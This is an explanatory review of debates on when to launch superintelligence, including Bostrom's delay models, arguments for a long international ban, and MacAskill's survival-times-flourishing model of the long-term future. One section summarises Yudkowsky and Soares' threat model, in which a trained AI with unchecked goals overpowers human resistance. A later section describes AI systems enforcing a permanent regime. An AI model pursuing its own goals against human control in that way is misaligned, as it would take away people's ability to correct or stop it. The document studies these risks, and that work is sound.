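Another version of the model lets developers test the system as they go. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's actual risk, so testing can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Decision-makers start with no idea which of seven risk levels they face. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent, because they can launch early if the tests go well and wait a long time if they don't. Bostrom says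 testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years, but an 85-year-old with heart disease can't. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time. But if a life is more or less complete at about seventy, such a policy should favour a later launch, because an early one mainly endangers the young. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete by then, arguing that extra years seem unattractive at seventy mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

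### Objections to the 2026 paper

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people care about. It excludes people not yet born, counts few preferences beyond length and quality of life, and omits consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life at a 20 percent risk of universal death, would find the offer absurd.

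Bostrom says that the analysis covers only one ethical perspective, leaves the impersonal one for later work, and does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom advance a reckless conclusion while remaining able to disown it. Other critics made a similar complaint in the discussion under the forum version, and Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to examine the parts separately. As for consent, a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds.

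That is a good defence of doing the calculation but a weaker defence of how the paper presents the results. The concluding section calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds on only one view. Bostrom accepted that readers might quote the paper carelessly.

A deeper objection is that people alive now want humanity to continue. If their wishes count, the end of the human race harms them in a way that their own deaths do not. Bostrom replied that this belongs in the separate analysis of existential risk, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. One commenter supported him with a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all.

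The short waits depend on an almost complete indifference to what happens after the present generation. A commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to 6.3 percent. Across all the combinations in Bostrom's basic table, the same sacrifice added at least four years to the best wait.

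The model also does not distinguish extinction from mass death that leaves survivors if the expected number of deaths is the same. Bostrom notes that the risk figure can stand for the expected share of people who die, so a 50 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of half the population. This leaves out whether anyone survives, the difference that mattered most to Parfit.

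Concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out, which is reasonable as long as everyone concerned is already alive.

Several commenters wanted more attention to medical progress without superintelligence. If doctors could slow ageing by other means, fewer people would die during a delay. In the basic model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 100 years would lengthen the best delay from 8 months to almost 9 years.

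Bostrom accepts the point and works through an extreme case, in which the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI becomes available. In the five-year scenario with an 80 percent risk today, the best pause grows from 2.2 years to 7.4, and to 22 if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3. But he doubts that the death rate will fall that quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. He told commenters that progress on longevity had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. The paper models an early fall in the death rate without estimating how likely it is, so its main tables in effect assume that it won't happen.

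Other commenters worried about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. In the model, every failure has a value of zero. If y is the chance of 1,400 years as bad as the good ones are good, launching beats never launching only if x + 2y is below 97 percent. With x at 20 percent, launching is still better with y as high as 38 percent. Including such fates would therefore reverse the simplest result only if servitude were very likely or much worse than an ordinary good life is good.

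### The case for a very long ban

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the low starting risks in these tables. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose or check what goals a system will end up with. In their view, many different goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards, but few would be best served by keeping people alive once the system no longer needed them, and a system much more intelligent than humans could achieve its goals even if people resisted.

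They also argue that trial and error won't work here. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft by studying crashes. A method for controlling AI might pass every test on systems too weak to take over, but it would have to work the first time on one that could, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. No company can stop safely while its rivals continue, and nobody knows exactly which system will be the first one strong enough to take over, so they want all countries to stop together and well in advance.

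On this account, extra years of ordinary safety research may achieve very little, and a long ban is meant to change who does the research. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also lists cognitive enhancement among the developments that could make AI less dangerous.

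Bostrom's own assumptions support such a ban when combined with their inputs. Suppose launching today carries a 99 percent risk, and a 50-year ban would lower it to 10 percent by producing much better researchers. People now alive would then live an average of 14 more years if the launch happened today, 40 if it never happened, and about 390 with the ban. More than 70 percent of them would die before the ban ended, but the average is so high because the rest would have a good chance of living for centuries.

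With a lower starting risk, the two ethical views give different answers about the same ban. For people alive today, the ban is better than an immediate launch only if the risk of launching today is above 72 percent. On the impersonal view, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the ban gives a 0.86 chance of success, so it is better whenever the risk of launching today is above 14 percent. The AI researchers' median answers of 5 to 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment are below that threshold, and Christiano's 22 percent for an AI takeover is above it.

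However, an immediate launch is a weak alternative to compare the ban with. If ordinary safety work can cut a 20 percent risk by 10 percent a year, a 29-year pause gives a 0.96 chance of success, and the 50-year ban looks needlessly long. So Bostrom and the advocates of a ban disagree partly about ethics and partly about whether studying the kinds of systems that exist before it is too late can make AI safer.

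### How a pause can go wrong

A permanent ban would leave civilisation stuck, so the calculation has to include the chance that the ban is never lifted. If the 50-year ban has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban counts as worthless, the 50-year ban's chance of success drops from 86 to 77 percent. On the impersonal view, it would then be better than an immediate launch only if today's risk were above 23 percent.

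Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could become permanent. People may keep putting off a frightening step, like a swimmer who never quite gets into cold water. Or each generation of leaders may be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. The model doesn't produce this drift, because a year of safety work lowers the risk. If a new generation repeats the calculation after a year, the recommended wait is a year shorter.

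Other failures would make the delay more dangerous than necessary. If a pause exempted national security, military projects could continue with less public oversight. If it covered AI models but not chips and algorithms, developers could make a sudden, risky leap when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to stop again when stopping would help. Each of these failures lowers q, the chance of full success after a delay, so q for a ten-year pause depends on whether developers spend the decade testing carefully or competing in secret.

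Who pauses matters as much as how long the pause lasts. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra safety work. This needs no new authority to enforce it and ends on its own when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of militarisation and bad regulation. An international ban can last longest and is the most likely to become permanent, because no developer anywhere could lawfully continue.

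In early 2026, Bostrom judged that the leading company was only a few months ahead, so a pause by one developer would be short. As of late 2026, no worldwide ban of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want is in force, and companies continue to release stronger models. Bostrom suggests a more limited arrangement for a close race between the United States and China. Both countries would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle.

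## Partial success: the Better Futures model of survival and flourishing

Bostrom's models of delay give every successful launch the same value. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the differences between surviving futures may matter more than the risk of not surviving. His essay series for the research organisation Forethought, *Better Futures* (2025), argues that civilisation will probably get through this century but then realise only a small part of its potential value. If so, we should expect partial success, and Bostrom's maxipok rule, which treats all "OK" futures alike, ignores most of what is at stake.

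### Survival times flourishing

The model multiplies two numbers:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids that loss, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The best feasible future is one so good that only one possible future in ten thousand would be better.

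MacAskill's example sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Removing all the risk raises S to 1 and adds 0.02. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 also adds 0.02. Raising F all the way to 1 would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The general formula for this ratio is the odds of S divided by the odds of F:

[S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

| S | F | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
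|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The ratio is the same whether each shortfall is removed completely or both are cut by the same proportion, such as 1 percent. The first three rows use MacAskill's figures. The last uses Yudkowsky's 95 percent chance of doom, which makes survival the larger problem. MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, that the argument fails for anyone with a very high p(doom). His own estimate of the risk is a little below 20 percent.

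*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), which derives the model, defines a "near-total loss" as a case where something has all but guaranteed that the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero. An AI takeover that produces nothing of value therefore counts as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it. So does Barnard's pleasant world, which misses 99.99 percent of the available value. Futures stuck at a higher value count as survival and lower F.

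A collapse from which people recover also counts as survival, because it leaves the long-run outcome open. To compare it with extinction, the forecaster has to estimate S and F again for the world after the collapse. If they are 0.7 and 0.08, that world is worth 0.056, and the collapse does 30 percent of the damage that extinction would do. But replacing extinction with such a collapse gains only 0.056 on a scale where full success is worth 1. A low F makes such a delay less valuable in absolute terms, even if it is still far better than extinction.

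S and F may also be linked. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The overall risk is 20 percent, but 95 percent of it comes from the badly run world, so the futures that preventing catastrophe would save are worth only 1.9 percent on average. Removing all the risk would then add 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the simple calculation. Higher risk could also go with a higher F. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than we think, an AI takeover is more likely but the best futures are also better. MacAskill finds this less persuasive and calls the matter debatable.

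### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

A future is worth 0.1 in this model if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9. The 0.5 threshold is a convenient boundary for full success, which requires most of the attainable value, so a future that realises a third of that value counts as a partial success.

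Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, on Earth or beyond it. There is no war, nature thrives, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Few people would give this up for a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction, so intuitively it is worth more than 0.6 on a scale where extinction is 0 and eutopia is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this judgement appealing but reject it, because such a world could contain an enormous moral mistake that none of its inhabitants would notice.

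One such mistake could be choosing the wrong population size. If total welfare is what matters, a small and very happy population might miss nearly all the value available. If a life improves the world only when its welfare is above some fairly high level, a vast population of modestly happy people could be worse than no population at all. Society could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds. If people own them like any other software, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. If they can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take political control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Often no policy looks safe on every reasonable view.

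Moorhouse and MacAskill say that unnoticed catastrophes are also normal. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and animal advocates point to tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery. Each group thinks most of the world fails to see an enormous wrong. This is good evidence that a rich society can go badly wrong by some people's standards, but weaker evidence about F, because a serious wrong need not remove most of a civilisation's potential value.

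Whether serious mistakes lead to a low F depends on how they combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02, because one very low score makes the whole product low. Small flaws also compound. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors that each score 0.9 and have a product of 0.35.

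In their toy model, each of five factors is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The average of these futures is worth about 5 percent of the best feasible one. Only about one in 160 is mostly great, and the best one in ten thousand score at least 0.64.

Both assumptions greatly affect the result. If the five scores always moved together, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high, even though no single factor had improved. Some dependence seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about population will probably think carefully about digital minds too. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, a typical future would score 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by comparing the future to a person who has everything but is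 severely depressed, and whose life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the best. That is plausible for depression, but it is less obvious that inequality, for example, would spoil a happy civilisation in the same way.

### Theories that are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill also sort theories of value into "fussy" ones, on which few futures come close to the best, and "easygoing" ones, on which many do. Total utilitarianism is fussy because it puts no upper limit on value, and twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A near-best future would also have to use those resources in almost exactly the best way. If some possible minds could have experiences thousands of times better than ours,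 a universe full of ordinary happy people would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

Many people prefer theories in which value levels off, so that beyond some point more happy galaxies hardly matter. Such a theory is easygoing only if value levels off in a particular way. If it is the value of the whole universe that levels off, the theory behaves in practice like one without a limit. The universe is so large that it probably contains many other civilisations, so ours can add only a little to the total, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight.

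Suppose instead that only humanity's own contribution levels off. The theory then has to say how good and bad things combine. Let g be the amount of good, measured in star systems that each contain a common-sense utopia, and let its value be f(g) = g / (1 + g). (The formula is only an illustration.) One utopia is worth 0.5, and a great many are worth almost 1. Now imagine that civilisation fills 10²² stars, and that one of those systems is as bad as a utopia is good. If the theory values goods and bads separately, the total is

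f(10²²) − f(1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

One bad star system among 10²² wipes out half the value. If the theory instead subtracts the bads before applying f, the total is f(10²² − 1), which is almost exactly 1. This second method is more lenient, but it also has an odd consequence. When a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy star system raises the value of the future from 0 to 0.5.

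A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a forum summary of the essay, proposed avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy star system makes almost no difference. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and credited the simplest version to the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng. But he added that the theory would probably favour near-term extinction. If good futures can't be worth more than 1 and bad ones have no lower limit, a 1 percent chance of a future worth −1,000 outweighs any amount of success.

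Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible theories are fussy. The objections to easygoing theories are serious, but fussy theories have problems too. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that if value has no upper limit, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd may reasonably keep substantial credence in a theory on which value levels off, even without a version that avoids every problem.

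### Agreement and trade

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people might aim for the best futures and reach them, either because most people come to agree on what is good or because those who disagree make deals.

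There are several reasons to expect agreement. People with very different outlooks already value health and freedom, and attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes in reasoning. People millions of times richer than people are today could satisfy all their own wants and still have almost all their wealth left for others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that these reasons are strong enough. People agree about health partly because it helps with almost any goal, but a life engineered for pure pleasure would look nothing like one engineered to fulfil ambitions. Small differences between moral views may grow as people pursue them further, just as two people walking from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Victims of past injustice could protest, but designers could create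 digital minds that never complain. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings.

Better Futures presents a dilemma as its main argument here. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, the correct view may be so strange that people learn it and have no wish to act on it. If there are no such truths, nothing guides people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and each would then see the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted. The argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures is close to ideal, since rough agreement would be enough to reach a broad range.

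The forum post *Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful. It argues that most people don't try to maximise anything and are content once they have enough, so abundance could free humanity to converge through reflection. But contented people may see little reason to reflect.

Trade requires only some people to have the right values. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with happiness. If the majority keeps one galaxy and the minority gets the other 20 billion or so, both groups get nearly everything they want. Tomasik (2013) had already argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for total control.

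Such deals work poorly when both sides want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. If they split the resources equally, each side gets about half of what it wants, unless they can find something that serves both purposes, such as minds that are both blissful and wise.

Threats could make trade do more harm than good. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does. Suppose that people who carry out threats use 1 percent of all resources to cause suffering, and that a unit of suffering counts 50 times as much as a unit of happiness. Even if everyone else uses their resources perfectly, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, just too little to be mostly great.

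Competition could also block both routes by producing a future that nobody chose, as could false ideas that spread so well that nobody can dislodge them. Concentrated power is especially harmful to trade, because a handful of rulers may include nobody with the right values. Majority rule can fail too, if voters ban something they care little about but a minority values above everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider trade the more promising route. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill puts F at 5 to 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*.

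### How early choices could last

A disappointing future counts as a partial success only if nobody ever corrects it. Critics of MacAskill's approach say that the effects of today's choices, except for extinction, will fade over thousands of years. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of what has brought down past regimes, including the deaths of their leaders.

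Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It could build an AI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and give it authority over every robot soldier and police officer. It could then store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all. As the working systems learn and change, officials could reload an original copy to check that the systems' goals haven't drifted. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

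The rulers might live indefinitely, or design citizens who sincerely support them and need no policing. In space, the first division of territory could be permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. That division might also happen early. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

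A regime needn't have all this at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how a short hold on power can grow into a long one. A government secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. Bostrom's breakout argument applies here. If every stage has a 90 percent chance of working, the regime has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but will eventually fall. If the chance of failure starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, the regime has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. The same takeover could therefore lead to a long delay or a permanently stuck future, depending on how quickly its rulers become more secure.

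All of this assumes that developers can give an AI goals that stay fixed for millions of years, which is far beyond current methods. MacAskill himself expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

He also doubts that extinction is a clear exception. He thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50 percent, there is only a 25 percent chance that the region stays empty. If whoever replaced us would do as well as we would, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it first appears.

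MacAskill thinks we know very little about what the best futures look like, so he doesn't want anyone to lock in a design for one. His aim is "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a society that is on the way to one of the best futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. It might have a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. Viatopia resembles a chosen delay because it is temporary and valuable mainly for what is likely to follow. It also has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and that may require some of the same tools that could make a tyranny permanent.

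### Objections to working on flourishing

MacAskill says that if the case for working on F fails, it is probably because F is hard to change. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for digital minds or distant galaxies need agreement between governments, and many people have no interest in such rules or would lose from them. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that it can also be unclear which changes would improve F, whereas preventing extinction is a clear goal. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse but also let them immediately outvote humanity.

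MacAskill answers that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago and that neglected problems often have some easy gains left. The precedent is encouraging, but people selectively remember the unpromising fields that later succeeded. Still, with his illustrative numbers of 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, closing 1 percent of the gap in F is worthwhile even if it takes up to 36 times as much effort as removing 1 percent of the risk to survival.

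The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment under the forum summary. If value is the product of many fragile factors, people who fix one of them will still get most of the others wrong. Their fix might raise the value of the future tenfold, but only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹, which is almost no gain. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where wisdom and bargaining tend to put things right, and the main danger is an interruption to that process, such as a permanent dictatorship.

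MacAskill replied that fixing one factor would be pointless if there were a hundred, but might not be if there were five. On convergence, he accepts Shulman's argument that we should act mostly as if we live in a world where people tend to find the right values, because more is at stake in such a world. He rejects the argument where value is easy to achieve only because the correct theory puts a limit on value, since 1 percent of the best future may be worth much less under that theory than under one without a limit.

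The model also assumes that F is positive. Another commenter under the launch post argued that survival could be bad if future civilisation contains vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. If F were −0.05, raising S from 0.8 to 1 would lower the expected value of the future by 0.01. MacAskill agreed that the point is important but expects wild animals to matter little. His reason is that the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use nearly all of it.

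The Effective Altruism Forum highlighted the series for a week in April 2026, and Moorhouse answered questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He warned that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best one can make it sound hollow, even though a world worth 0.00001 of the best might still contain far more joy and freedom than all of history so far. He also thought some optimistic positions were "not totally doomed". For example, someone who wants only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to be free of horrors could be confident of getting a great future through trade.

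One participant in the thread compared society to a ship that should keep improving itself as it sails, and asked why it should head for one small island that it will probably miss. Viatopia answers much of this objection because it is a plan for improving the ship. The remaining disagreement is whether to settle for a very good future that is easy to reach and hard to lose, which depends on how much better the best futures are.

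Another participant wanted an immediate pause in AI development, so that people could work on these questions before the transition. One person replied that an international pause in two years would be better, because more capable AI could help with the work and might make the pause ten times as useful. Bostrom prefers a late pause for a similar reason. In the S × F model, a pause that raised F from 0.10 to 0.11 would be worthwhile even if it lowered S from 0.80 to 0.73.

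### Where full success begins

Most people are unsure which theory of value is right, so they need some way to combine several. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three theories:

| Future | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
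| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A simple average across the three theories gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, which makes it mostly great. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of the theory without limits to less than a billionth of what it was, even in choices that had nothing to do with distant galaxies.

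They favour methods that give the theory without limits more influence. If its stakes are 1,000 times as high as those of the other two, the utopia is worth

(1,000 × 0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 1,002 ≈ 0.002

So the same future moves from full to partial success even though the person's credences haven't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these comparisons "very thorny" and don't insist on any one method.

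A forecast of events therefore can't determine the probability of full success by itself. Suppose a forecaster gives civilisation an 80 percent chance of surviving in the ordinary sense and, if it survives, a 55 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a future close to the best on every theory, and a 40 percent chance of something much worse, such as a lasting tyranny. On a theory that values the utopia at 0.8, the probability of full success is 0.8 × 0.60 = 48 percent. On the theory without limits, it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percent, and the other 44 percentage points move to partial success. Under the strict definition in the *Supplement*, S also changes, because a permanent utopia worth 0.0001 counts as a failure to survive.

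Even after choosing a theory, a forecaster can't calculate the probability of full success from F alone. An F of 0.1 could mean a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and otherwise almost nothing, or a future certain to be worth 0.1. But F does set a ceiling if no surviving future is worse than extinction. At most 20 percent of surviving futures can then be worth 0.5 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1. With S at 0.8, the probability of full success is then at most 16 percent. Ord gives humanity about an even chance of eventually achieving something close to the best possible future, at least three times that ceiling, although he and MacAskill put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at nearly the same level. They may expect different outcomes after that, or expect much the same outcomes but value them differently.

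## A worked assignment of probabilities to all four classes

None of the estimates so far gives a probability for every class, but a forecaster can work one out in six steps:

1. Fix the event and the time horizon.
2. Make the classes exclusive, so that every future belongs to exactly one.
3. Estimate how the first attempt at the transition ends.
4. Divide the probability of delay among the three final outcomes.
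5. Attach a value to each outcome.
6. Vary the inputs and see which ones change the answer.

### From the first attempt to a final table

The event in this example is the first attempt to build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The forecaster judges how things stand in 2150, then allows another 100,000 years for any delay to end. That is long enough to rebuild even on Rodriguez's pessimistic estimates.

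The classes need equally definite boundaries. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum 2020) points out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. Here, full success means a lasting future worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. Extinction means the end of the human species. Partial success covers every other lasting future, and delay covers any setback that looks recoverable in 2150, including a ban. If a future fits two classes, it goes in the one that accounts for most of the loss.

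These probabilities are illustrative. The forecaster gives the first attempt a 20 percent chance of full success, 45 percent of partial success, 20 percent of delay and 15 percent of extinction. The 20 points for delay consist of 16 for a delay followed by a second attempt, 3 for a delay that turns out to be permanent stagnation, and 1 for a delay in which the survivors die out. The second attempt, if it happens, has a 20 percent chance of full success, 50 percent of partial success and 30 percent of extinction.

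| Percentage points | Full success | Partial success | Extinction | Still to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 20 | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| Second attempt (16 points) | 3.2 | 8 | 4.8 | |
| Setback never ends | | 3 | | |
| Survivors die out | | | 1 | |
| Final result | 23.2 | 56 | 20.8 | 0 |

The second attempt goes worse than the first, which has a 25 percent chance of full success and a 19 percent chance of extinction if it doesn't end in delay. The example also assumes the second attempt can't end in another delay. If it had the same 20 percent chance of delay as the first, only 3.2 percentage points would remain to divide, so further rounds would change little.

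Now let full success be worth 1, partial success 0.1 and extinction 0. These values take the impersonal view and assume that nothing of value replaces humanity. The expected value of the future is

0.232 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.208 × 0 = 0.288

A forecaster who counted every delay as extinction would get an expected value of 0.20 + 0.045 = 0.245, about 15 percent too low. The missing 0.043 comes from a 20 percent chance of delay, so a delay is worth 0.043 / 0.20 = 0.215. In this example, turning an extinction into a delay does a little over a fifth as much good as turning it into a full success.

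### Which input matters most

If recovery is half as likely, 8 points lead to a second attempt instead of 16, and the other 12 still split three to one between stagnation and extinction. The table compares this change with raising the value of partial success to 0.5. Its last column gives the loss from a delay as a share of the loss from extinction, both measured against today's expected value of the future.

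| Inputs | Final full / partial / extinction | Expected value | Value of a delay | Relative loss from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2 / 56 / 20.8 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 25% |
| Recovery half as likely | 21.6 / 58 / 20.4 | 0.274 | 0.145 | 47% |
| Partial success worth 0.5 | 23.2 / 56 / 20.8 | 0.512 | 0.435 | 15% |
| Both changes | 21.6 / 58 / 20.4 | 0.506 | 0.405 | 20% |

The value of partial success matters most for the expected value of the future. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.224, while halving recovery subtracts only 0.014. The first change is larger, but doubling the value to 0.2 would still add 0.056, four times the effect of halving recovery. Halving the chance of full success at the first attempt, and moving those 10 percentage points to partial success, would subtract 0.09.

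The likelihood of recovery affects the last column most. If recovery is half as likely, a delay does nearly half as much damage as extinction, rather than a quarter as much. So a government deciding whether to spend its money on preventing extinction or recoverable collapses should study recovery first, even though the likelihood of recovery hardly affects the overall forecast.

Halving the probability of recovery also makes extinction slightly less likely, because fewer civilisations reach the second attempt, which is the more dangerous part of a delay. The probability of extinction is therefore a poor measure of whether recovery plans are working.

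Finding the value at which a conclusion changes also helps. In Clancy's model, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent a year to mortality and can't end civilisation. In this section's example, a delay is better than extinction unless the average stuck future is worth less than −0.29. Someone who expects most stuck futures to be mildly bad should still prefer the delay, but someone who expects many of them to be permanently terrible might not.

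### Where the inputs could come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They rated ten kinds of method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria. All the sources they found on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

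Beard and colleagues match methods to hazards, not to the four classes, but their ratings suggest which methods to try for each part of the estimate.

| Part of the estimate | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural hazards | Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | High |
| Outcome of the first attempt | Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low |
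| Collapse that causes a delay | Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| Recovery and the second attempt | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low |

Extrapolation works best for hazards with a long record, such as asteroids, and is much less dependable when the record is open to interpretation. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

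The best-known kind of structured discussion is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Good questioning can also help. When the researcher David Manheim interviewed experts on infectious disease, they first said that no natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked them what fundamental reason ruled it out and what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always stop such a disease.

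A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which every event has a probability for each combination of its causes. This suits the delay share, because a severe war could make both recovery and the second attempt go badly. Suppose half of all collapses are mild, with a 95 percent chance of recovery and then a 30 percent chance of full success. The other half are severe, with chances of 65 and 10 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, but the correct figure is

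0.5 × 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.175

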